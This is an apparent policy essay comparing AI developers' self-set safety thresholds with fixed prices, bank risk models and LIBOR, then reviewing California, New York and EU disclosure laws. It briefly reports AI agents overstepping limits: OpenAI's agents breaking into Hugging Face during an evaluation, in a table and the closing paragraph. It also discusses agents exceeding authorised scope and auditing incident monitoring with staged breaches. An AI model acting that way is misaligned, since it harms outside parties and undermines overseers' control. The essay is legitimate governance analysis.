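Suppose a city fixes the price of bread at $2, and at that price people want 150 loaves but bakers make only 100. A queue forms and grows until the wait deters the extra customers. If the last customer to get a loaf would have paid $3 and values her time at $10 an hour, the wait settles at about six minutes, because that much of her time is worth the extra $1 she would have paid. Other customers may secretly pay the baker an extra dollar, and the baker may make smaller loaves or stop baking. The official price stays at $2 throughout, so a record of that price alone would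 show none of these effects.

Similar things happen when demand is weak. Means noted that the output of goods with rigid prices often fell sharply during the Depression, while farm prices fell a lot and farm output only a little. Hayek observed that when quoted prices are rigid, much of the adjustment happens in the other terms of the contract. American steel is a well-documented case. In 1943 the Bureau of Labor Statistics collected more than 2,200 price series from 629 firms that bought steel directly from mills, and compared what they had paid with the quoted prices. Stigler and Kindahl report the results for hot-rolled sheets.

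| Quarter | Purchases below the published price | Average price paid, as a share of the quoted price |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 1939 | 79% | 92% |
| July–September 1939 | 96% | 85% |
| April–June 1940 | 78% | 94% |
| April–June 1941 | 15% | About 100% |
| October–December 1941 | 7% | About 100% |
| April–June 1942 | 2% | About 100% |

Steel mills often gave discounts while they had spare capacity and before the government imposed price ceilings. In 1939 and 1940, a buyer's invoice was therefore a better guide to the steel market than the mill's published price.

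Some of the rigidity came from how companies reported their prices. In the bureau's early records, 16.8% of the price changes that companies reported for metals and implements fell in January, compared with an expected share of about 7.6%. For metals whose prices came from trade publications or government offices, January's share was 7.7%. Stigler and Kindahl conclude that many manufacturers reported only once a year. Harry McAllister, an economist who later studied the data, found that the bureau recorded about four times as many price changes for intermediate materials when five or more companies reported as when only one did. A self-reported number can thus look stable because one company supplies it and seldom updates it.

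### Budgets that give way

In *The Soft Budget Constraint* (1986), the Hungarian economist János Kornai calls a budget constraint soft when an organisation can spend more than it earns because someone else, usually the state, will cover the difference. The state can do this with subsidies, tax exemptions or easy credit, and the constraint is softer the more likely a rescue seems. Kornai's earlier *Resource Constrained versus Demand Constrained Systems* (1979) argued that a firm has a nearly insatiable demand for resources when the state almost automatically covers its losses. This helped to explain why socialist economies were chronically short of goods.

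A safety team's budget can become soft in the same way. Suppose the team has 100 units of computing power and five possible projects, which each need 50 units and which it values at 10, 8, 5, 3 and 1. With a hard budget, the team runs the first two and gives up the third, so another 50 units would add a project worth 5. If managers approve every request, the team runs all five, and its spending of 250 units reflects only the number of projects it proposed.

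A safety team can also end up with less than its budget. If product teams can borrow its chips before every launch, a budget of 100 units may provide only 60 in practice. Refused requests, like those of OpenAI's superalignment team, therefore usefully supplement a published budget. But a team that loses nothing by asking will ask for a lot, so outsiders would also need to know what the refused projects were.

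Kornai later added, in *The Soft Budget Constraint* (2014), that the problem develops when people come to expect bailouts, and that a single bailout does not create it. Similarly, a threshold gives staff a reason to finish safeguards only if they expect a launch to be delayed until the safeguards are ready. One exception may do little harm, but once engineers plan their schedules around exceptions, the threshold no longer affects their work.

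The decision to make an exception can also move up the organisation. Kornai's *The Soft Budget Constraint Syndrome in the Hospital Sector* describes how each level of decision-making pushes the burden of overspending and debt up to the next. An AI developer's testers and managers could similarly pass an unwelcome result up until it reaches an executive who is also responsible for revenue.

### Transfer prices and internal carbon prices

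Companies also set transfer prices, which are the prices one division charges another for goods or services. Mises noted that the branches of a large enterprise keep separate accounts, and he argued that these accounts make sense only because the branches can value labour and materials at outside market prices.

An invented example shows why a division might misreport its costs. One division makes a component for $40 a unit and sells it to another. The first unit is worth almost $100 to the buying division, and each further unit is worth $1 less. If head office sets the transfer price at the true cost of $40, the buying division takes 60 units and the company gains $1,800, but the supplying division makes no profit. If the supplying division claims that its cost is $70 and head office believes it, the buying division takes only 30 units. The supplying division then books a profit of $900,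 and the company's total gain falls to $1,350. The buying division, in turn, has an incentive to understate what the component is worth to it.

An outside seller limits the damage from misreporting. If another firm offers the component at $45, the supplying division can't charge more. The buying division then takes 55 units and the company gains about $1,788, which is less than 1% below what it would gain if the division reported accurately.

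A developer may charge its own teams for computing power, and the transfer price it sets affects how large its safety budget looks. If it doubles the price of an hour of chip time, a safety team that runs the same experiments will appear to have twice the budget in dollars. Outsiders could correct for this by using the price at which cloud companies rent out similar chips, provided the developer publishes how many hours the team used.

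An internal carbon price is closer to a safety threshold, because a company uses it to take account of harm to other people. The company assigns a cost to each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. It may charge its divisions a fee or use a shadow price, which managers apply only when evaluating investments. Companies can base the figure on the carbon taxes they expect to pay, an estimate of the damage from emissions, or the price needed to meet their own emissions target.

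An internal carbon price affects emissions only if it is high enough to change a decision. Suppose a company can build a plant for $100 million that will emit 1 million tonnes over its life, or a cleaner one for $130 million that will emit 400,000 tonnes. The cleaner plant costs $30 million more and emits 600,000 fewer tonnes, so managers will choose it only if the internal price is above $50 a tonne. A company with a price of $20 would build the same plant as a company with no price. Comparing the emissions of companies with and without internal prices can also mislead, because companies that already planned to cut emissions are more likely to adopt one. A list of the investments that the price changed would be better evidence.

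Outsiders can at least compare an internal carbon price with a carbon tax or the price of emission permits, but they have no such figure for the risk from an AI model.

### Trading against a safety threshold

A researcher who thinks a developer's threshold is too lax can publish a criticism, but unlike the tin dealer, she can't profit from being right. People could bet on whether a company will declare a threshold crossed, but the payout would depend on the company's decision as well as on the danger. Anyone who bet on a catastrophe might be unable to collect. Investors can trade a listed developer's shares, but the share price reflects the owners' expected profits, and a pause that made everyone safer could lower it.

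Lange's trial-and-error method also works badly for thresholds, because it is easier to see that a threshold is too strict than that it is too lax. If it is too strict, customers complain about refused requests and the sales team loses contracts within days. If it is too lax, nothing may happen for years, and the first evidence may be a disaster. A developer that adjusts its thresholds in response to the errors it sees will therefore tend to loosen them, even if its managers are sincere.

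Outsiders can still look for the equivalents of queues and side deals. Each has at least one innocent or unrelated explanation.

| When a price is fixed | At an AI developer | Example | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side payments and discounts | Waivers and generous readings of a rule | xAI said its limit on lying did not apply to a coding model. | The rule may have been meant for chat models. |
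| Queues | Delays | Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026. | It may have lacked the chips to serve more customers. |
| Shortages | Refused requests for resources | OpenAI reportedly denied processors to its superalignment team. | Most teams want more than they get. |
| Worse goods at the same price | Incidents | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. | A developer that monitors its models closely finds more incidents. |
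| Sellers who leave the market | Departures | Jan Leike resigned and said his team had struggled for computing power. | People also leave over pay, strategy or personal conflicts. |

These events are harder for a developer to control than the wording of a threshold, and some leave it with less money or fewer staff. But simply counting them could put candid developers at a disadvantage. Suppose two developers each relax a rule five times in a year. The first records five waivers, while the second records one and calls the remaining four interpretations. An outsider who counts waivers will think the second developer is stricter. Once outsiders start counting, the first developer has a reason to copy the second, or to rewrite the rule so that it needs no waiver. The reasons for each exception, and what happened afterwards, are harder to disguise than the total.

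### Why a threshold is not a price

A price is an exchange ratio, so at $50 a tonne a manager knows how much to spend to avoid one more tonne of emissions. A threshold is a rule about when to act, and a model just below it may be almost as dangerous as one just above it. A steel price that stays the same through a slump is probably a poor guide to the market, but a threshold is meant to stay the same even when keeping to it becomes expensive. Hayek's complaint that official prices change too slowly therefore applies to outdated tests, but much less to a developer's promise to stop at the threshold.

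The steel investigators could also measure how misleading the published price was by comparing it with invoices. When a developer waives a safety rule, outsiders may learn of the waiver, but they have no comparable record to show how far the threshold was from the right level. Even a working market might not produce one, because most of the people a catastrophe would harm take no part in the sale of the model.

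Liability insurance could supply part of the missing price. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has a reason to inspect the developer and to charge less for better safeguards. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $2,000 billion, and it buys a policy that pays at most $1 billion. The insurer's expected yearly payout for the disaster is 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million. Anyone who knew that amount and the policy limit could calculate the 1% risk, even though the policy would cover only a two-thousandth of the damage.

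In practice the premium would also cover other risks. If the insurer also expects to pay $30 million a year for ordinary claims, such as faulty advice to customers, it needs $40 million to break even. If the chance of disaster were a tenth as high, at 0.1%, it would need $31 million. The two premiums differ by less than a third, and an outsider could easily attribute that gap to ordinary claims or the insurer's profit margin. To make the difference in catastrophic risk visible, the insurer would have to publish a separate price for catastrophic harm.

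The insurer would also need a way to estimate that harm. Car insurers have data on millions of past accidents, but an insurer of frontier AI would depend heavily on the developer's own tests, and any mistakes in those tests would carry over into its premiums. If the policy is capped at $1 billion, the insurer pays the same amount whether a disaster costs $2 billion or $2 trillion, so it has no financial reason to distinguish between them. It has even less reason to consider a catastrophe so large that no court would be left to enforce the claim. Premiums are therefore likely to be most informative about accidents that are serious but small enough for an insurer to cover.

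## Banks' own risk estimates and the LIBOR interest rate

Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to learn from, but banks have records of millions of loans, most of which end in repayment or default within a few years. Since 2007, regulators in many countries have let large banks estimate the risk of their own loans and have used those estimates to decide how much capital each bank needs. Economists have been able to compare the estimates with how the loans turned out.

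A bank's capital is the money its owners have invested and the profits they have left in the bank, not money it has borrowed. Capital absorbs losses, so a bank with more of it is less likely to fail. Owners often prefer to hold less, because borrowing raises their return when the bank does well and the government may protect depositors if it fails.

### How a lower estimate saves capital

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, writes the international rules on bank capital. Its first agreement, in 1988, gave each type of asset a fixed risk weight and required banks to hold capital worth 8% of the weighted total. Loans to companies had a weight of 100%, so a €10 million loan required €800,000 of capital regardless of how likely the borrower was to default. Banks could therefore earn more by lending to riskier companies without holding more capital.

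The second agreement, Basel II, offered an internal ratings-based approach. A bank that uses it estimates the probability that each borrower will default within a year, and a Basel formula turns this estimate into a capital requirement. In the simpler version, the default probability is the only risk figure the bank estimates itself.

Suppose a bank lends €10 million without collateral and puts the borrower's default probability at 0.38%. Under the formula, 8.3% of such borrowers would default in a year so bad that only one in a thousand would be worse. The formula assumes that the bank loses 45% of what defaulting borrowers owe, or about 3.7% of its lending, and subtracts the 0.17% that the bank would expect to lose in an average year. Adjustments for the length of the loan and a general safety factor then raise the remainder by about 45%, to 5.19%, so the bank needs €519,000 of capital.

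If the bank had estimated 0.49%, it would have needed 5.85%, or €585,000. Lowering the estimate by about a tenth of a percentage point therefore lowers the requirement by €66,000 on this loan, or €66 million on a thousand like it. The difference is also hard to detect, because a thousand such borrowers would produce about four defaults a year under the first estimate and five under the second. Behn, Haselmann and Vig calculated both percentages for the median loan in a study of German banks, *The limits of model-based regulation* (2021).

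### Reported risk and actual defaults

German supervisors approved banks' models one loan portfolio at a time, over several years. During that period, a bank reported default estimates for all its corporate loans, but only the estimates in approved portfolios affected its capital requirements. Behn and colleagues used this overlap to study the 45 German banks that adopted the model-based approach, using data from 2008 to 2012.

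In portfolios where the estimates had no effect on capital, they closely matched actual defaults in 2008 and were slightly too high afterwards. In the approved portfolios, they were too low in all five years. The economists sorted 237,985 loans from these portfolios into four groups by the bank's own estimate.

| Bank's estimate of default | Actual default rate, as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per €100 lent, using the estimates | Capital per €100 lent, using actual defaults |
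|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

The underestimates were largest for the loans that banks rated safest, where a lower estimate also reduces required capital most under the Basel formula. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

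This happened even though supervisors had to approve the models. Before approval, a bank had to show that it had used its model internally for at least three years, and afterwards it had to validate the model every year.

### Honest mistakes or shading?

A bank's estimate can be too low even if nobody deliberately tilted it in the bank's favour. The approved portfolios might have contained unusual borrowers, for example. To account for this, Behn and colleagues compared estimates for companies that had borrowed from two of the banks, one whose estimate affected its capital and one whose estimate did not. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same company would default within a year, but the estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower.

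The interest rates that the banks charged suggest they knew the risk was higher than they reported. For the same company in the same year, they charged higher interest on loans in the approved portfolios, although they had reported a lower risk. The economists had to infer these interest rates from company accounts and could do so for only a small part of the sample, so this evidence is more limited than the comparison of estimates.

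Another innocent explanation is that some banks are more optimistic. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared fifteen banks' estimates for loans that several banks had made jointly. One bank's default estimates were on average 25% below the median for the same loan, and another's were 69% above it. Banks with less capital gave lower default estimates, by about 0.07 percentage points for each percentage point of difference in their main capital ratio.

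The link between low capital and low risk estimates also appeared when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, so it can't be explained by some banks always being bolder than others. It was stronger for privately held borrowers, for which there is less public information to check the bank's estimates against. The low-capital banks' estimates were also worse at explaining the interest rates they charged, as one would expect if the banks had left out some of what they knew. Because the study compares banks with each other and not with later defaults, it can show that one bank's estimates are lower than another's but not which are right.

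Much of the disagreement between banks is probably honest. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) also found large differences among nine American banks' default estimates for shared loans, but only a few banks gave consistently high or low estimates.

Bad models are a third possibility, especially in a financial crisis. *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) tests this possibility using trading risk, which banks report as a figure called value-at-risk. A 99% value-at-risk of $50 million means that the bank expects to lose more than $50 million on only one trading day in a hundred. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. A bank that estimates this figure accurately should average about 0.63 exceptions in a quarter of 63 trading days, however large its bets are, because a bank that takes more risk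 should report a higher figure.

The sixteen banks in the study averaged 0.09 exceptions a quarter before the crisis, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 afterwards. Their average for the whole period from 2002 to 2013 was 0.54, which looks like a good record. Someone who checked only that average would have missed that the banks' risk estimates failed during the crisis, when people most needed them.

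Because a crisis can raise the number of exceptions at all banks, Begley and colleagues compared banks within the same quarter and adjusted for each bank's usual record. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. They estimate that such a bank understated its risk by about 20%. In the quarter after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same shortfall in equity was associated with 4.35 more exceptions.

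Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, studied 115 banks in 21 countries. After supervisors approved a bank's internal models, its risk-weighted assets fell by an amount equal to about 2.9% of its total assets. For the average bank, that raised the reported capital ratio from 10.6% to 11.2% without any new capital. The reported risk might have fallen because banks had become safer, or because the old rules had overstated the danger.

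The decline in reported risk was concentrated among weakly capitalised banks. It was smaller in countries with strong rules on external audit and larger where the supervisor had many such banks to oversee. Real improvements in safety should not depend on how badly a bank needs to save capital or how closely it is watched. Before banks failed or needed rescue, reported risk rose at those using the standard rules but fell at weakly capitalised ones using internal models. Controlling for detailed types of loan left only 148 observations, and the average decline was then no longer statistically significant, though the decline at weakly capitalised banks was.

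These studies use different data and comparisons, but in all of them estimates were lower where a low estimate was worth more, a pattern that random mistakes would not produce. None of the studies includes an admission that a bank deliberately lowered its estimates.

Banks may not have had to change any numbers to shade their risk estimates. Behn and colleagues found no significant drop in a bank's estimate for an existing borrower when the loan moved to the new rules. But by 2010, banks had underestimated defaults on new loans made in the first year of the rules by about a percentage point more than on loans made the year before. A loan officer who distrusts a company's management can leave that impression out of the file, and no supervisor will know. An AI developer's test results could become too favorable in the same way once a launch depends on them, if testers stop following up odd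 results that nobody has asked about.

### What the estimates still got right

A biased estimate can still rank risks correctly. In the German table, the capital that actual defaults would have required rises steadily from €6.10 to €14.30, so the loans that banks called safest were the safest. The old flat rule would have required €8 regardless of risk. Behn and colleagues also found that the approved models were better than the banks' other models at telling future defaulters from sound borrowers.

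The same is true of whole banks, with an important exception. Mariathasan and Merrouche (2020) compared two ways of predicting which banks would fail between 2007 and 2010. Under Basel II, capital relative to risk-weighted assets was the better predictor when the risk of a crisis was low, but a crude ratio that didn't use the banks' risk estimates was more reliable when that risk was high.

An outsider could treat an AI developer's tests similarly. If a developer reports that its new model is better at helping with cyberattacks than its last one, the ranking is probably informative even if both scores are too low. The claim that either model is below a danger threshold depends on the absolute level, which was the least reliable part of banks' estimates.

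### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

Bank supervisors check value-at-risk figures by counting exceptions. Over 250 trading days, an accurate 99% figure should produce 2.5 exceptions on average. The Basel rules sort banks into three zones: green for up to four exceptions, yellow for five to nine, and red for ten or more. In the period that Begley and colleagues studied, a bank in the green zone had to hold capital equal to three times its ten-day value-at-risk. The multiplier rose through the yellow zone and reached four in the red.

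Because of chance, the number of exceptions is an imperfect test of whether a bank estimates its risk accurately. An accurate bank has an 11% chance of five or more exceptions in a year. If daily results follow a bell curve, a bank that reports its risk 12% too low doubles its expected exceptions to five, yet has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone. Supervisors could catch more such banks by lowering the limit on exceptions, but they would also wrongly flag more banks whose estimates are accurate.

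The penalty multiplier was also too low to deter a large understatement on its own. Suppose a bank's true value-at-risk is 100, so that an honest report would require capital of 300. If it reports 70, it needs only 210 at first. It should then have about thirteen exceptions a year, which would probably put it in the red zone and raise its multiplier from three to four. Its requirement would then be 280, still less than the 300 for an honest report. Any further deterrence had to come from supervisors' powers to demand more information from the bank and, in extreme cases, forbid it to use its own model.

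Begley and colleagues found that banks' behaviour changed near the line between the green and yellow zones. Banks with two or three exceptions in the past three quarters averaged 0.50 in the next quarter, while those with four to seven averaged 2.48. A bank that expects to be in the yellow zone anyway already faces much of the extra scrutiny, so it has less reason to be careful. Model quality is unlikely to change suddenly between three exceptions and four, so it probably doesn't explain the jump. Only 24 observations fell in the yellow group, so the size of the jump is uncertain. Sizova, writing on the same rules, considers how a regulator could set penalties and capital requirements together so that a bank does best by reporting truthfully.

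The count of days when losses exceed value-at-risk is reliable only if the bank records those losses accurately. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that most banks tested their models against profits that included fees and commissions. If a bank loses $55 million on its positions and earns $10 million in fees that day, it records a loss of $45 million, which seems to be within a value-at-risk of $50 million.

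An AI developer could submit to the same kind of test for frequent harms. Suppose it forecasts that its agents will exceed their authorised scope in one task out of 100,000, and its customers run a million tasks a week. It should then expect ten incidents a week. If the forecast is right, only about 1.4% of weeks should have eighteen or more, so a few such weeks would show that the forecast was too low. Successful jailbreaks, fraud committed with the company's models and filter failures may also be frequent enough to test.

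A developer that counts its own incidents and faces penalties for exceeding its forecast, though, has a reason not to look hard for them. Outsiders can estimate how many it misses by secretly staging breaches. If the developer's monitoring catches 60 of 100 staged breaches and logs 12 real incidents, then about 20 real incidents probably took place. This works only if the staged breaches are about as hard to detect as the real ones.

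The method is useless for catastrophes that have never happened. If a bank has a 1% chance of an exception each day, a supervisor can expect 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 1% a year, the same test would take 250 years. A good record of forecasting frequent incidents helps a little, because it shows that the developer can forecast something and is willing to be checked. But the banks' good record from 2002 to 2006 was a poor guide to their record in the crisis, and catastrophic misuse of AI may have different causes from ordinary incidents.

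Outsiders can apply the other comparisons used on banks to AI developers without waiting for a disaster. British regulators asked several banks to assess the same portfolio, and the banks' answers implied very different amounts of capital. Regulators could give several AI developers the same description of a model and its safeguards and ask each to estimate the residual risk. This would identify companies whose estimates are unusually low, but it would not show whether the whole industry is too optimistic. As with the German interest rates, outsiders could also compare what a company reports with the figures it uses in its own decisions. Such a comparison revealed the gap between Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI had sped up its research.

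### A floor under the estimates

The third Basel agreement limits how far a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own risk models. Under a rule called the output floor, the bank's total requirement can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard rules would require, though the requirement for a single loan can.

For a bank that makes only loans like the €10 million one above, the standard requirement is 8%, so the floor is 72.5% of that, or 5.8%. Without a floor, lowering the default estimate from 0.49% to 0.38% cuts the requirement from 5.85% to 5.19%. With the floor, the requirement falls only to 5.8%, which removes nearly all the benefit of shading the estimate without the supervisor having to discover which estimate was honest.

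The floor has drawbacks. A bank with such safe borrowers that an honest estimate would require only 4% must still hold 5.8%, and making its lending safer would not lower that requirement. It may move towards riskier loans, which earn more interest and need no extra capital until the bank's estimated requirement exceeds the floor. A bank whose honest estimate would require 7.5% can still understate its risk and hold only 5.8%.

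By the end of September 2025, the floor was in effect in around 80% of the Basel Committee's 27 member jurisdictions (Basel Committee, 2025). Not all of these jurisdictions apply the full 72.5% yet. The European Union started at 50% in 2025 and plans to reach 72.5% in 2030. In the United States, the banking agencies proposed a new package of capital rules on 19 March 2026, according to a law firm's summary on Columbia Law School's blog. *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks* had projected that the floor would raise requirements for almost a quarter of banks by 2028, compared with 6% at the end of 2021.

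A floor for AI would set minimum safeguards by a measure that the developer doesn't control. A law might require basic misuse filters and a certain level of security for every model trained with more than a given amount of computing power, whatever the developer's own tests showed. The developer could use its tests to justify stronger safeguards or to partly relax some of them, but it could not go below the minimum. This would apply to developers that slant their results as well as those that make honest mistakes.

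This is the most useful lesson from banking for AI thresholds, but the regulator needs a crude measure that tracks the danger reasonably well. The standard rules for banks draw on long experience of which kinds of borrower default. Computing power is a weaker guide to what an AI model can do, because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less of it. The minimum could be too low to constrain dangerous models, or high enough to burden harmless ones. Regulators would have to revise it often, and developers would lobby over each revision.

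### How LIBOR worked and why it failed

LIBOR, the London interbank offered rate, was for decades the reference rate for mortgages, business loans and financial contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Every working day, each member of a panel of large banks estimated the interest rate it would have to pay to borrow from other banks shortly before 11 a.m. For most of the 2000s, the dollar panel had sixteen members. The British Bankers' Association, a trade body, discarded the four highest and four lowest estimates and averaged the other eight.

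The banks had two reasons to distort their answers. Their own traders held contracts whose value depended on LIBOR, and some asked the colleagues who submitted the answers to raise or lower them. During the financial crisis, banks also wanted to avoid the embarrassment of a high answer. The association published each bank's answer every day, so a bank that admitted to paying more than its rivals publicly signalled that other banks distrusted it. In June 2012, Barclays agreed to pay about £290 million after British and American authorities found that it had distorted its answers for both reasons. Several other large banks paid penalties later.

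A single bank could move the published rate, even though the association discarded the four highest and four lowest answers to make manipulation pointless. Suppose sixteen honest answers run from 2.01% to 2.16% in steps of 0.01 percentage points, so that the middle eight average 2.085%. If the bank at 2.10% submits 1.90% instead, the association discards its answer, but the 2.04% answer moves into the middle eight and the average falls to 2.0775%. On contracts worth $100 billion, that change is worth almost $1.9 million over three months. Several banks acting together could move the rate further. If all sixteen understate their costs by 0.3 percentage points to look healthy, the published rate falls by the full 0.3 points, because the answers that remain after discarding are all too low by the same amount.

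The question was also hypothetical, which made a false answer hard to prove. A bank that had not borrowed that morning had to guess what it would have paid, and several guesses could be reasonable. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the trader Tom Hayes's 2015 conviction for rigging LIBOR. It held that the jury should have decided whether his bank's answers were genuine opinions, but the trial judge had in effect decided this for them.

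After the scandal, Britain made LIBOR submissions a regulated activity, delayed the publication of individual banks' submissions by three months and told banks to rely on real transactions where they could. There were too few of these because banks had largely stopped making each other unsecured loans lasting several months. In 2017 Andrew Bailey, then head of Britain's financial conduct regulator, said that for one currency and loan length, the panel banks had made only fifteen relevant transactions in the previous year. Most LIBOR rates ended after 2021, and the dollar panel closed in June 2023.

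The Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates SOFR, the main replacement for dollar LIBOR, from records of actual overnight loans secured by US government bonds. These loans typically total more than a trillion dollars a day. A bank can no longer move the rate by giving a false estimate. It would have to lend or borrow huge sums at unfavorable rates, and even that would have little effect.

Much of what AI developers report resembles the banks' LIBOR estimates. Developers judge, for example, whether a model would significantly help a novice make a weapon. That question is hypothetical, the developer has a stake in the answer, and honest experts could disagree about it. Averaging several developers' answers, or discarding the extreme ones, would correct for one careless company but not for a bias they share. If the estimates are public, each company also has a reason not to report the highest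 risk. An industry limit based on scores from the developers' own code, such as OpenAI's proposed perplexity measure, has the same weakness.

In AI development, the closest equivalents to transactions are records of past events, such as agents' logged actions, computing power billed by a cloud company, and results of tests run by someone other than the developer. Regulators could base more of their rules on these records. But replacing LIBOR with SOFR also changed what was measured. LIBOR was meant to include the risk that a bank will fail to repay, while SOFR includes almost none of that risk because it is based on overnight loans secured by government bonds. A measure of AI risk based only on recorded events would similarly be harder to manipulate, but it would leave out the catastrophes that the thresholds are meant to prevent.

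## Disclosure rules and penalties for false statements

After the LIBOR scandal, Britain made it a crime to deliberately mislead when submitting a benchmark estimate. Few of the statements that AI developers make about their own thresholds carry similar consequences. Such a statement gains credibility when the developer must publish it, the wording is precise enough to be false, someone else can check whether it is false, and the developer faces consequences if it is.

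"We take security seriously" fails the second condition because no event could prove it wrong. "We tested this model for 200 hours before release" is precise, but it fails the third condition if only the developer holds the records.

### Laws in California, New York and the European Union

All three laws let developers keep writing their own thresholds.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
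|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the thresholds? | The developer | The developer | The developer, in measurable terms, for dangers that include four the code names |
| Must the developer follow them? | Yes | Yes | Companies that sign the code undertake to. Others must show another way of controlling the risks. |
| What must it report? | Its framework, a report on each new model, serious incidents within 15 days, and confidential summaries of the risk from internal use | Its framework, and serious incidents within 72 hours | Its framework and a report on each model, both to the EU's AI Office, and serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |
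| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its fuller duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The law clearly meets the first condition, a duty to publish. On the second, it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether the developer follows its framework, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. So a developer that wrongly reports a model as below its threshold breaks this rule only if it was dishonest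 or unreasonable.

California's attorney general enforces the state's AI safety act, and Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* gives three examples of likely violations: not publishing or updating a framework, not making the required disclosures, and not reporting an incident. An official can easily see that a framework is missing, but would usually need someone inside the company to reveal that a published one contains a false statement. The act allows whistleblowers to sue over retaliation, and once they make an initial case, the burden of proof shifts to the company. Only the attorney general can sue to enforce the act's other provisions.

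The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI said that its framework was ambiguous, shows how the second condition can fail. The attorney general can take such a dispute to court under SB 53, but a developer can still argue in its defense that its own wording was unclear.

New York's law largely follows California's. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The final law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and report on them every year, which may give New York a better chance of noticing a false statement.

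The European rules are stricter on three of the four conditions. They apply to more models, because the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). The code requires developers to define measurable levels of risk for cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to withdraw it, and fine a company for supplying misleading information. The public learns less than the AI Office, because developers send the office the full documents but have to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risk.

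A developer can obey any of these laws by setting a threshold that no model will reach for years and truthfully reporting that its models are below it. The European code gives officials the most room to object, because they can question whether the developer's reasons for accepting a risk are adequate.

### Attempts to override the states

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law, but by early December 2026 Congress had passed no statute pre-empting SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the attempts so far to override state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws and withheld some broadband grants from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a proposed statement that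 federal rules already override some conflicting state laws. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to do this. An executive order can tell federal officials to sue a state, but only a court or Congress can remove the state's law.

The leading bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53 covers two of these areas. On 19 November Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, proposed a federal "floor" instead, which would let stricter state laws stand. Deciding which laws are stricter could be difficult if, for example, a state law had a shorter reporting deadline than the federal one but a smaller fine.

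*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. A rival draft from Anthropic would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). In June the company had written that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

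*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November. That seems to make a federal floor more likely than a ban on state rules. At a debate on 1 December, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia criticised the proposed federal act's three-year limit on state rules, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

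### Anthropic's separate compliance framework

SB 53 requires a developer to follow its published framework, so the scope of that duty depends on which document counts as the framework. Anthropic published a separate "frontier compliance framework" for this purpose on 19 December 2025, two weeks before the law took effect (*Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, 2025). Its Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. Breaking a promise that appears only in that policy probably would not violate the duty to follow the framework, but falsely claiming to have kept the promise could still violate the ban on misleading statements.

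Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that the compliance framework covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control. The voluntary policy has since dropped cyberattacks, so the compliance framework is broader in that respect.

In a list that Mowshowitz reprints, Nathan Calvin says the compliance framework contains "no binding provisions whatsoever" on internal deployment, which is a company's use of a model in its own work. Some of the most serious dangers arise during internal deployment. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and a model can speed up AI research without any customer using it.

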